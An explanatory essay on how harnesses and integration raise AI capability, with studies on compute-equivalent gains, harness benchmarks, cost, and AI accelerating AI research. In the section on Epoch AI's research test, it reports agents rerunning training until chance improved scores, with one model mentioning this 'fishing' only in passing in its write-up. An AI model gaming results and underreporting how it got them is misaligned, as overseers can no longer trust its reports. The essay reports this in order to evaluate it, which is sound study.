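The missing part can be outside the model. A harness that does little more than keep a list of attempts, prompt the model for more and discard the bad ones can help even a strong model. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) examines why, and whether a model can learn to do without the harness.

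They compare reasoning to finding a path through a network of one-way streets. Each junction is a state of the problem, such as a half-finished proof, and each street is a valid next step. The model only has to judge whether a street leads directly from one junction to another. The harness keeps a list of the junctions it has reached. It queries the model to find new junctions one street away from those, adds them to the list, and repeats until it reaches the destination or finds no new junctions. With N junctions, this takes at most N² queries and memory proportional to N.

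Without the harness, the model would have to decide in one pass over the whole map whether a route exists. A transformer, the usual design for language models, has a fixed number of layers, so it performs a fixed number of rounds of computation per pass, however large the map. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, it can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve. Finding a directed path is among the hardest problems in NL, the class that a computer can solve with very little memory if it can guess correctly. If a transformer of this kind could solve path-finding on every map, all of NL would lie within TC⁰, which complexity theorists widely believe is false.

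If the length of the written reasoning grows only with the logarithm of the input's size, the model would still be limited to TC⁰, because there are few enough possible reasoning texts for a circuit of fixed depth to check them all in parallel. Longer reasoning can go beyond this limit, because the model can then carry out the search one step at a time, much as a harness does.

The theorem concerns all possible maps, including the hardest, as they grow without limit. It does not show that a particular model will fail on ordinary problems, so Gai and colleagues also ran experiments. They recorded a model working inside a harness and trained a second model of the same size, the student, on the records. In small tests with nested brackets and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the student performed much worse than the model with its harness. More records, longer training and different record formats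 did not close the gap. A student could match a simpler harness on familiar kinds of bracket sequences, and larger students did better throughout.

In an arithmetic test, the gap between models with and without a harness closed abruptly. Each problem took 20 steps, and the team trained models to write out only the initial steps, varying how many. When the number of written steps went from 18 to 19, accuracy without the harness rose sharply and matched accuracy with it.

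The most realistic test used competition mathematics and Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The harness had the model write many solutions independently, then merge them in groups until one was left. With 85 calls per problem, it solved 43.6%, compared with about 31% for a single call. The student levelled off at about 36%. Training more of its parameters added only 2.2 points, but a student with 4 billion parameters matched the harness.

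This supports the idea that the student was too small, but a larger model is usually better at mathematics to begin with, so the result does not isolate the ability to imitate a harness. The gain of about 13 points also took 85 calls. Gains were harder to get from QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model trained to write Olympiad proofs and already strong for its size. Harnesses with five to seven calls did not clearly improve its results. One with 40 calls did, but the record of a run was over five times as long as the model's context window, too long to train a student on in one piece.

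A forecaster can infer from this that some integration gains will last until the next, larger model arrives, because training the current model on the harness's records is not enough to remove them. The gains may shrink when the larger model arrives or when developers let a model reason for longer.

### Where to expect a large gain

Suppose a company has an AI assistant that reads invoices, matches them to orders and pays them. A second invoice reader about as good as the first is mostly a substitute and adds little, unless the two make different enough mistakes that comparing their readings catches them. A tool that matches invoices to orders is a complement, because reading an invoice correctly helps little if the assistant then pays for goods that never arrived.

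Even a complement adds little unless it removes a clear bottleneck. If the assistant's work takes 20 steps that each succeed 95% of the time, perfecting one raises the overall success rate only from 36% to 38%. The company can test whether a step is a bottleneck by having an employee do it by hand for a week. If the share of invoices paid correctly hardly changes, automating that step better will not help much either.

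The company also needs checks that stop an error before later steps build on it, and their position matters. In Kremer's model, the most skilled workers do the last stages, because a mistake there wastes all the earlier work. He gives the example of Rembrandt's workshop, where assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands only if their work was acceptable. For the invoice assistant, the most valuable check is probably the one just before the money leaves the account.

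## How much capability has integration added to AI systems?

A company can measure what a new tool adds to its invoice assistant by counting the invoices paid correctly before and after. Gains on different tasks are harder to compare, because ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten on a general knowledge test may reflect very different amounts of progress. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposes a common unit, training compute, which is the amount of computation used to train a model. A technique's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which developers would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without it.

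### Measuring a gain in training compute

The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the performance, p, of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure the performance, p*, of a model trained with the same compute, with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute, C′, that a model would need to reach p* without the technique.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The training should be optimal throughout, so that C is the least compute that could produce p.

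Toolformer, for example, is a language model with 6.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned to use a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translation system and a calendar. Its training took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations (C). Nobody had trained a series of larger versions without tools, so Davidson and colleagues used GPT-3 for the third step. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train. Toolformer beat it on factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates, so C′ must be larger than GPT-3's compute, and the gain (C′/C) is more than 20.

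On other questions, Toolformer beat a model with only about seven times its compute. In translation, it showed no significant improvement despite having a translation tool. The figure of 20 also depends on comparing two model families that differ in design and training data, so tools may not explain the whole difference.

When scores exist for models of two sizes, researchers can estimate the gain instead of only setting a lower bound. Suppose performance rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. If r times as much compute adds D points to the score and a technique adds d points, the compute-equivalent gain is

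r^(d/D)

One example is a technique for training a model that checks solutions to mathematics problems. Marking every step of the training solutions, instead of only the final answer, added about 8 points. Using about 200 times as much training compute added 20 points, so the technique was equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of 200^(8/20), or about 8.

The formula gives very large numbers when extra training barely helps. If ten times as much training compute adds 20 points, a technique that adds 6 points is equivalent to doubling the compute. If the tenfold increase adds only 2 points, the same 6-point gain is equivalent to using 1,000 times as much compute. One of the survey's estimates was 1.2 million, and Davidson and colleagues accept that some of these figures look implausible.

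### What the 2023 survey found

Davidson and colleagues applied this measure to five kinds of technique: tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several candidate solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. The table gives an example of each.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost per use, relative to before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on some tests | About 0.1% | 1 |
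| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 |
| Harness that searches over possible actions (LATS) | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 |
| Picking the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 | About 2.5% | 1 |

Most of the techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning for them typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. Many people could therefore make a released model more capable, so the survey recommends that developers include a safety buffer when judging whether a model is safe to release.

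These results describe the models of 2020 to 2023 and are less precise than they look. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments. They took scores from papers whose authors had reason to choose tests on which their technique did well, and many of the estimates are only lower bounds. When Davidson and colleagues recalculated the gain from step-by-step reasoning with data from newer models, it was smaller. The measure also doesn't work for tasks that no bare model can do at all, such as operating laboratory equipment, because no amount of training compute would match the harness.

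Integration, as used here, requires the model to stay the same, so much of the survey is not about integration. Better fine-tuning data changes only the model, and even Toolformer combines new connections with a little extra training. LATS left its model unchanged, but used about 80 times as much computation per problem.

The survey also had too little data to estimate the combined gain from all these techniques. Multiplying the lower bounds for Toolformer, step-by-step reasoning and picking the best solution would give a gain of almost 5,000, but Davidson and colleagues expect the true figure to be much lower. They describe AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, whose developers added six techniques one after another. Together, the additions raised the share of problems solved from 6.7% to 12.2%, although three of the six slightly lowered the score.

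### When an AI system builds the harness

In 2023, people designed nearly all of these techniques by hand. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a strong model could build a harness for a weaker one. The weaker model, usually GPT-5.4-mini, answered questions about what characters in a story believe or want, such as where Anna will look for her keys if someone moves them while she is out.

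Each builder, such as GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, worked in an ordinary coding agent. It had 195 sample questions with answers and could write any program (a harness) around the weaker model. The researchers then ran the finished harness on 3,900 questions from the same four benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).

| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini without a harness | 0.488 |
| GPT-5.4, its larger relative, without a harness | 0.619 |
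| GPT-5.4-mini, average of 57 AI-built harnesses | 0.763 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, best AI-built harness | 0.912 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, human-inspired harness | 0.939 |

GPT-5.4-mini scored higher with each of the 57 harnesses tested than it did on its own, by an average of 0.275. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a stronger model, scored 0.761 without a harness. Fourteen of the 15 harnesses tested with it raised that score, and one lowered it to 0.685.

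More computation was not the main source of the gain. Only three of the 57 harnesses had the model vote among several answers, and the harnesses that made it reason step by step scored about the same as the rest. GPT-5.4-mini could build useful harnesses for itself, which averaged 0.681. But Opus 4.7 built better harnesses the more it reasoned while writing them, with scores rising from 0.711 at the lowest reasoning setting to 0.856 at the highest.

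Most of the improvement seems to have come from code that replaced the model. In the best run, ordinary code or fixed rules answered 86% of the questions. In another run, they answered nearly all of them, and the score was still 0.879. Code worked especially well on the BigToM benchmark. Many answers there depend on whether a character saw something change, and a program can often detect that from the wording.

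Qian and colleagues argue that finding such patterns is a legitimate skill and not cheating, since the builders never saw the full test. That is a fair judgement of the builders, but code fitted to the wording of four benchmarks would probably fail on the same kind of question in a different form. The gain of 0.275 is therefore a poor measure of how much better GPT-5.4-mini became at reasoning about beliefs.

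Even MuMA-ToM, the benchmark that was hardest to reduce to rules, leaves this open. GPT-5.4-mini's average score on it rose from 0.47 to 0.71 with five of the builders. In the runs that recorded the source of each answer, code produced about 36% of the answers. If the code was always right and the model still got 47% of the rest right, the score would be about 0.66.

### Why stronger models gain less

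The same five builders raised GPT-5.4-mini's score by 0.262 and Gemini's by only 0.110. Gemini had less room to improve because it already answered about three-quarters of the questions correctly. The harnesses removed similar shares of the errors each model made on its own, about 51% for GPT-5.4-mini and 46% for Gemini, after subtracting the new errors they caused.

Those new errors matter more for a strong model. Suppose a model gets a share b of the questions right, and a harness fixes a share f of its errors but spoils a share k of its correct answers. The change in its score is

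f × (1 − b) − k × b

The eight best harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini corrected 83% of its errors and made 7% of its correct answers wrong. The table shows how a harness with these rates would affect models of different strength.

| Score without the harness | Score with the harness | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | +38 |
| 75% | 90.5% | +15.5 |
| 92% | 92% | about 0 |
| 98% | 93% | −5 |

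Gemini scored 98% on MuMA-ToM without a harness and 96% on average with one. On another benchmark, Hi-ToM, its harnesses lowered its score by about four points from 82%, although the formula would predict a rise. A strong model's remaining errors are probably harder to fix, so f falls as well. Builders partly allowed for this by leaving more questions to Gemini itself.

Harnesses may still matter as models improve. A harness can supply work that a model cannot do in a single pass, such as a long search, and strong models still make many errors on harder tests that a harness could help fix. Near the top of a test, a smaller gain in points can also be equivalent to a large increase in training compute, because extra training adds few points there too. None of the newer comparisons described here converts its results into compute-equivalent gains, which would require a series of similar models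 trained at different scales.

### The same model in different harnesses

The clearest evidence of a gain with the same amount of compute comes from the *Frontier AI Trends Report* by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The report, which covers models released up to October 2025, says AISI staff spent two weeks improving a harness for cybersecurity tasks. They changed the tool for running commands, the standing instructions and the way the agent organised long tasks. The success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points with the same model and token limit. The best harness reached a 25% success rate with only about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one used.

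*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), from the research organisation METR, found no such gain. It compared those two commercial agents with METR's own harnesses, ReAct and Triframe, using the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. In ReAct, the model acts, looks at the result and acts again. In Triframe, the model proposes several actions, rates them and carries out the best one.

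Claude Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens per task in either harness, and GPT-5 had 16 million. When the researcher repeatedly resampled the results at random, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and giving Claude Code four times as many tokens hardly changed its result.

The two findings are compatible. AISI's staff tuned a harness for one kind of task, whereas METR tested general products designed to work alongside a person. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a task by offering further help, although no user was present. METR's baseline was also a working agent with tools, so the result shows only that a more elaborate harness added little to a simple one.

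Larger differences appear when researchers compare many harnesses. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on three benchmarks. For three of the models, the table shows the share of 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4 that each solved.

| Harness | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 49% | 57% | 11% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 52% | 35% | 17% |
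| PI | 60% | 30% | 11% |
| openJiuwen | 54% | 41% | 29% |
| Developer's own harness | 56% | 49% | not tested |

Claude solved more tasks than GPT in OpenHands but far fewer in PI, so a ranking of models can depend on the harness. Each task had only one counted run, so the seven more tasks GPT solved in PI than in OpenHands could easily be luck. Luck is much less likely to explain why Claude solved 17 more tasks in OpenHands than in PI.

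Some of these differences come from small details. Kimi K3 once ran an image-editing program with a script that did not close it. In openJiuwen, the command timed out after five minutes, and the model then found the mistake and finished the task. PI sets no time limit unless the model requests one, so the same mistake left the agent waiting until the task's 40-minute deadline. Across two of the benchmarks, 34 runs in PI stalled on a command that never finished.

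The gap between the best and worst harness reflects both how much good harnesses help a model and how much bad ones hold it back. If a model could solve 50% of the tasks in a plain, reliable harness but scores 30% in another, the 20-point gap comes from the second harness being poorly built, not from ability the first one added. These gaps are useful to someone choosing a product, but a forecaster needs a fixed baseline.

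The gaps are smaller on more ordinary work. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks such as updating records and preparing reports. For nine of the models, scores in the best and worst harnesses differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points out of 100. For the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, which is small enough to run locally, the gap was 39.2 points. Models with higher average scores tended to vary less, which fits the results from Qian and colleagues.

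A gap of 5 to 9.5 points can still matter as much as the choice of model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about three points higher than GPT-5.6 Luna on average, but Luna scored 69.5 in Claude Code while Sol scored 66.5 in the Nanobot harness.

### Extra computation at run time

A harness can also raise a score just by letting the model do more work. In an extreme case from the 2023 survey, a version of AlphaCode with 300 million parameters that generated a million candidate programs per problem beat one with 9 billion parameters that generated a thousand. The larger version had taken about 100 times as much training compute. Counting the smaller version's advantage as an integration gain would ignore the extra compute needed to run it.

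AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* shows the same effect in agents. AISI and the security company Irregular gave models much larger token budgets than testers normally allow. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points. An average run at the higher limit cost around $10.

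AISI's improved harness reached 25% success with roughly an eighth of the tokens, so it was worth about three doublings of the token budget. This is a convenient way to express an integration gain when the equivalent in training compute is unknown, but the estimate applies only to the tasks tested and that level of success.

The harness and the token budget also complement each other. AISI's agents needed a tool that condensed their earlier work to fit in the model's context before they could use 50 million tokens. AISI says it cannot precisely divide the gain between the harness and the model, but newer models made better use of the extra tokens than older ones in the same type of harness.

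Li and colleagues did not give the harnesses equal budgets, but extra computation does not explain every difference in their results. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra solved more tasks in PI, at $4.66 per task, than in DeepSeek Harness, at $19.94 per task.

### Tuning to the test

*Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that changing the harness alone changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. It also warns that testers who customise a harness for each model may fit it to the benchmark's quirks, raising the score without improving the system.

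That benchmark has become a weak basis for measuring integration. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls it increasingly contaminated, meaning that its problems or solutions have leaked into training data. Epoch AI labels it "Flawed". Its scores rose significantly in February 2026 after an upgrade, but according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the upgrade changed the harness, the software environment and the token limits together, so the harness's contribution can't be isolated.

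The same caution applies to a trend AISI found on SWE-bench. In late 2024, the best agents had a success rate almost 40% higher than the best models in a minimal harness, and the gap has since shown signs of closing. Harnesses may be adding less because developers now train some of the same abilities into the models. But AISI notes that the benchmark may be too easy for the newest models, or that harness builders may not have adapted to them yet.

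In a more careful test of one kind of tuning, Yao and colleagues chose the best harness for each model on one set of tasks, then measured the benefit on other tasks. Compared with using a single harness for all models, this raised the share of tasks completed in full by 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points. It changed the average score, which gives credit for partly finished work, by no more than 0.14 points. Much of each winning harness's apparent advantage therefore did not carry over to new tasks.

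The next table shows how far each comparison separates integration from these other sources of improvement.

| Comparison | Model stays the same | Equal run-time budget | Protection against tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | Often not | No | Little |
| Qian and colleagues | Yes, but code often replaces it | No | New questions from the same benchmarks |
| AISI, cybersecurity | Yes | Yes | Tuned on separate tasks |
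| METR | Yes | Yes | Used existing harnesses |
| Li and colleagues | Yes | No | Mostly default settings |
| Yao and colleagues | Yes | No | New tasks to test the choice of harness |

AISI says it tuned its harness on separate tasks, but it also calls the tested tasks its "development set", so its protection against tuning to the test is less certain than the table suggests. Even so, AISI and METR come closest to isolating the effect of integration, and their results range from no detectable gain to a gain of nearly 10 points. Both measure gains over a harness that already lets the model act and see the results. Moving from a bare model to such a harness adds much more, because it makes whole kinds of task possible, but most of today's products already have one.

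### Savings can be larger than gains in ability

Harnesses often differ more in cost than in score. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) found a 40-fold difference in token cost between harnesses, while the share of tasks solved differed by at most 8 percentage points. The pattern held for both models tested. In the study by Yao and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol cost almost three times as much to run in Nanobot as in OpenClaw and fully completed fewer tasks.

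At the costs and success rates measured on Terminal-Bench 4, $1,000 would pay for GPT-6 Astra to attempt about 215 tasks in the PI harness and solve about 129. In DeepSeek Harness, the same money would pay for about 50 attempts and solve about 26. PI's success rate is only 8 points higher, but it solves about five times as many tasks for the money. Most of the saving came from making fewer calls to the model (2,560 instead of 11,879 over the whole benchmark) and giving it much less text to process each time it could not reuse earlier work.

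## Do the gains build on one another over time?

A company that moves its agents to a cheaper harness may solve several times as many tasks for the same money, but it can make that switch only once. The gain compounds if the company uses the savings, or the agents themselves, to build a better harness or model, which then helps build the next one.

### What compounding would look like in data

Economists who study research often use an equation of this form:

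dA/dt = c × E × A^φ

A is the stock of useful things people have built so far, or the level of capability reached. E is the effort put into adding to it, including working hours and computing, and c is a constant. The exponent φ measures how the existing stock affects the next addition. If φ is zero, past work makes no difference. If it is above zero, each unit of effort adds more as the stock grows, so the gains compound. If it is below zero, people have used up the easy improvements and the next ones are harder to find.

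Dividing by E gives the output per unit of effort, c × A^φ. Dividing by A instead gives the growth rate, c × E × A^(φ−1). The table shows how both change when A doubles and effort stays the same.

| φ | Output per unit of effort | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | falls to 71% | falls to 35% |
| 0 | unchanged | falls to 50% |
| 0.5 | rises to 141% | falls to 71% |
| 1 | rises to 200% | unchanged |
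| 1.5 | rises to 283% | rises to 141% |

The first sign to look for is therefore that each comparable new system takes less effort to build, or equivalently that output per unit of effort rises. A rising growth rate is a much stronger sign. When φ is 0.5, gains build on one another, but percentage growth slows. AI could change this by supplying some of the effort. If E grows in proportion to A, the growth rate is proportional to A^φ and rises whenever φ is above zero.

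A large number of new components does not show compounding, because the count doesn't measure the effort that went into them. If ten times as many people each publish one skill a month, the registries grow ten times as fast even if φ is zero. Better evidence would be new skills that contain older ones and take less time to write as a result.

A total can also grow at a rising rate without any compounding, if its faster-growing part becomes a larger share of it. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives the example of AI companies' revenue, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and Anthropic's share of the total was rising. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 9 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold.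 Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company has sped up. An overall measure of AI ability could accelerate in the same way if a fast-improving skill, such as coding, made up a growing share of the measure.

### From systems to models and back

Gains in modular AI would most plausibly compound through a loop in which better systems lead to better models, which in turn lead to better systems. Schiestle and Imbrie describe four routes by which one advance leads to another. A better model can lead to a better model or a better compound system, and a better system can lead to a better system or a better model. Without the last route, people who build systems could improve only other systems, and model developers would have to produce all the progress in models.

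Step-by-step reasoning completed most of this loop. Language models first became good enough to follow instructions and examples in their context. Users then found that prompting a model to reason in steps improved its answers. OpenAI trained o1 to reason this way without the prompt, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and reported that its performance kept improving as it spent longer on a question. Once the technique was built into a model, it spread quickly. DeepSeek announced R1 in November 2024, and Alibaba released its own reasoning model a week later.

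The new models then made better systems possible, since an agent that can carry out a hundred steps in a turn can do work that one limited to six cannot. They also gave harness builders something new to work on. OpenAI found that two settings raised GPT-5.6's score on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well AI handles unfamiliar interactive puzzles. One condenses the record of a long task. The other keeps the model's earlier reasoning available to it, which wasn't needed until models reasoned at length.

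Reasoning also moved some of the cost from training to use. Schiestle and Imbrie cite an illustration by Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI. A developer might get the same performance by raising the cost of a query from $0.01 to $0.15 as by raising the cost of training from $1 billion to $10 billion. The developer would save $9 billion on training but pay 14 cents more per query, so the saving would be gone after about 64 billion queries.

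### Does each round add anything?

Training a harness technique into a model may only replace the harness. Suppose a model solves 50% of a set of tasks on its own and 60% with its best harness. The table shows two possible results for the next model.

| | Model alone | With its best harness |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 50% | 60% |
| Next model, if training only replaces the harness | 60% | 60% |
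| Next model, if a new harness adds to it | 60% | 70% |

In both cases, the bare model improves by ten points, but someone already using the harness gains nothing in the first case and ten points in the second. The relevant comparison is between the best system before and the best system after. Adding up every gain in the second case (ten points each from the first harness, training and the new harness) gives 30 points, but the real improvement, from 50% to 70%, is only 20.

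OneGen, from researchers at the Chinese company Ant Group, looks mostly like replacement. Many AI assistants use one model to find relevant documents and another to write an answer from them, while OneGen uses a single model for both. Schiestle and Imbrie describe its performance as competitive with two-part systems, and its main benefit is efficiency.

AlphaGo Zero added much more. It merged AlphaGo's two networks into one, and after three days of training it beat AlphaGo, which had trained for several months, by 100 games to 0. Within months, DeepMind had a more general version that also played chess and shogi. AlphaGo Zero also learned entirely from playing against itself instead of starting with human games, so the merger was not the only change. It kept AlphaGo's search procedure, so even this very successful network did not replace the whole system.

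Step-by-step reasoning probably did some of both, since it made the old prompt largely unnecessary but also made longer tasks possible. To show compounding, the second round of improvement would have to take less effort than the first or gain more for the same effort, and nobody has compared successive rounds in this way. AISI found that elaborate harnesses may be losing their lead over minimal ones on SWE-bench, which would be consistent with models replacing their harnesses. But it is difficult to train a small model to imitate its own harness, which suggests that replacement is often incomplete.

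### Computer-checked mathematics

If reuse compounds anywhere, it should compound in computer-checked mathematics. A mathematician or an AI agent writes each proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof assistant checks every step. Once a lemma (a smaller result on the way to a larger one) has passed, anyone can use it by citing its statement, without reading its proof. Later changes to the proof cannot break their work as long as the statement stays the same. Few software components have an interface this exact. Testing also takes little effort, because the proof assistant accepts or rejects each proof, so nobody has to wait for users to find the faults.

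Two very large proofs appeared in autumn 2026. In September, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that dozens of agents under one researcher wrote the computer-checked proof in 11 days. In October, Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents, directed by its staff, finished in 24 days, or about 625 pages of the human proof a day.

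For comparison, Georges Gonthier and colleagues finished a computer-checked proof of the odd order theorem, one early step in the classification, in 2012. It took them six years, partly because they had to build a library of basic algebra first.

It is unclear how much of the later speed came from such libraries. By 2026 there was a lot to reuse. Mathlib, the main library for the proof assistant Lean, has more than 200,000 theorems, and Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London had been leading a public project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem since 2024. But Gonthier's team worked in a different proof assistant, Coq, and a lemma from one system has to be translated or proved again before it can be used in another. The agents were also far better than any that existed a few years earlier, they worked in parallel, and they had published human proofs to follow. Any of these could account for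 much of the difference between years and days.

Researchers can measure how much reuse contributes to a formal proof, because the proof identifies every earlier result it depends on and they can count how many came from existing libraries. They could also have the same agents formalise similar theorems with and without a library, and repeat the test as the library grows. If the library reduced the work by more each time, that would be good evidence of compounding. Comparing two different theorems from two companies cannot show such a trend.

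Finished proofs can also become parts of later proofs. Many results about finite groups assume the classification of finite simple groups, so a checked proof of the classification would let people check every step those results depend on. But most of the lemmas inside that proof may never be useful elsewhere. Similarly, an intermediate part in Arthur and Polak's circuits helped only if its function was needed again.

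Reusing unchecked parts saves work but can also spread their errors. OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October 2026, including formal versions of many of the proofs. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day, after a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. The company also revised 14 other manuscripts that day. A proof assistant would normally catch a wrong sign in a proof, but it cannot detect that someone has formalised the wrong theorem.

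### Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI research is a much messier case, but it matters more for the forecast. If agents help build better models, and better models make better agents, research effort grows along with capability.

OpenAI estimated in November 2026 that its agents completed 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI. Success varied greatly with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing code for running models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

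This variation makes the overall trend harder to interpret, because the mix of tasks changed during the year. If half of an agent's tasks were training-run checks and half were this kind of coding, its overall success rate would be 52%. If its users learned to give it three checks for every coding task, the rate would rise to 65.5% without any improvement in the agent. Choosing better tasks for an agent gives the company a real but one-time gain.

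Spending also rose. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reported that the median researcher's use of agents cost more than $600 a day in mid-August. By October the figure was $2,400. Researchers ran more experiments than ever, but they also had much more computing power, so the increase doesn't show that they produced more per unit of effort if effort includes computing. People still directed much of the work, and over half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks in the six months before September needed at least one human intervention.

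Some evidence does point to the loop. Several OpenAI teams held sessions to help researchers fix their experiments, but attendance fell as agents took over the troubleshooting. One team stopped holding the sessions and used the time to improve other systems. Researchers interviewed for the November report credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for training the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Interviews cannot show how much difference that help made.

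Producing more code is weaker evidence, as the gap between programmers' output and their releases suggested. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding, and each result needs fixed amounts of coding and other work. Even if coding took no time, they could at most double their results by spending all their time on the other work. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, considers a similar model of Anthropic's research. If code output grows by more than such a bottleneck allows, some of the extra code is probably going into ideas that are less likely to work or that nobody would have bothered to test before.

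### Can agents reuse an idea?

Epoch AI tested whether agents could do a whole research project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a better method for the later stages of training. The test compared their work with a method that humans had recently invented and neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

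Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable's method brought no improvement. A more generous reading would give Sol 35%, but its method slowed training, and the 15% figure compares results after similar amounts of time. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. A person would therefore have to check everything the agents reported, which adds to the work each result requires.

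The follow-up tests are more relevant to reuse. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the human paper in training, but neither matched its result. Astra did best, with a partial copy of the method. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it, got several bad results and gave up. Unlike a lemma, which can be used as soon as it is cited, a published training method can leave out details needed to reproduce it, so the agents still had to work out how to get the method working.

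This was one task, and Epoch AI says recent models do far better than models from a year earlier. Finishing a project alone is also a demanding standard. Long before agents can meet it, they can speed up research a good deal by fixing broken experiments and watching training runs.

### Has progress itself accelerated?

METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026 looking for an overall effect. The measure it could publish was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

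METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the gap could mean that the index understated the capability of Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the argument that AI caused the acceleration.

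If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Progress comes from training compute and from better algorithms. Let s be the share that came from algorithms before. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve faster by a factor of

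1 + 1/s

The required speedup in discovering algorithms is 3 if algorithms contributed half and 2.5 if they contributed two-thirds. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of their product, so tripling it with the same computing takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra gets a range of four to nine. Because the easy ideas also run out sooner, she raises her estimate to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12.

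Cotra's calculation starts from METR's estimate, so it does not confirm that estimate, and the staff reports are only impressions. The calculation does show why a steady doubled pace already depends on AI contributing more each month, since with φ below zero the same effort would produce less and less progress.

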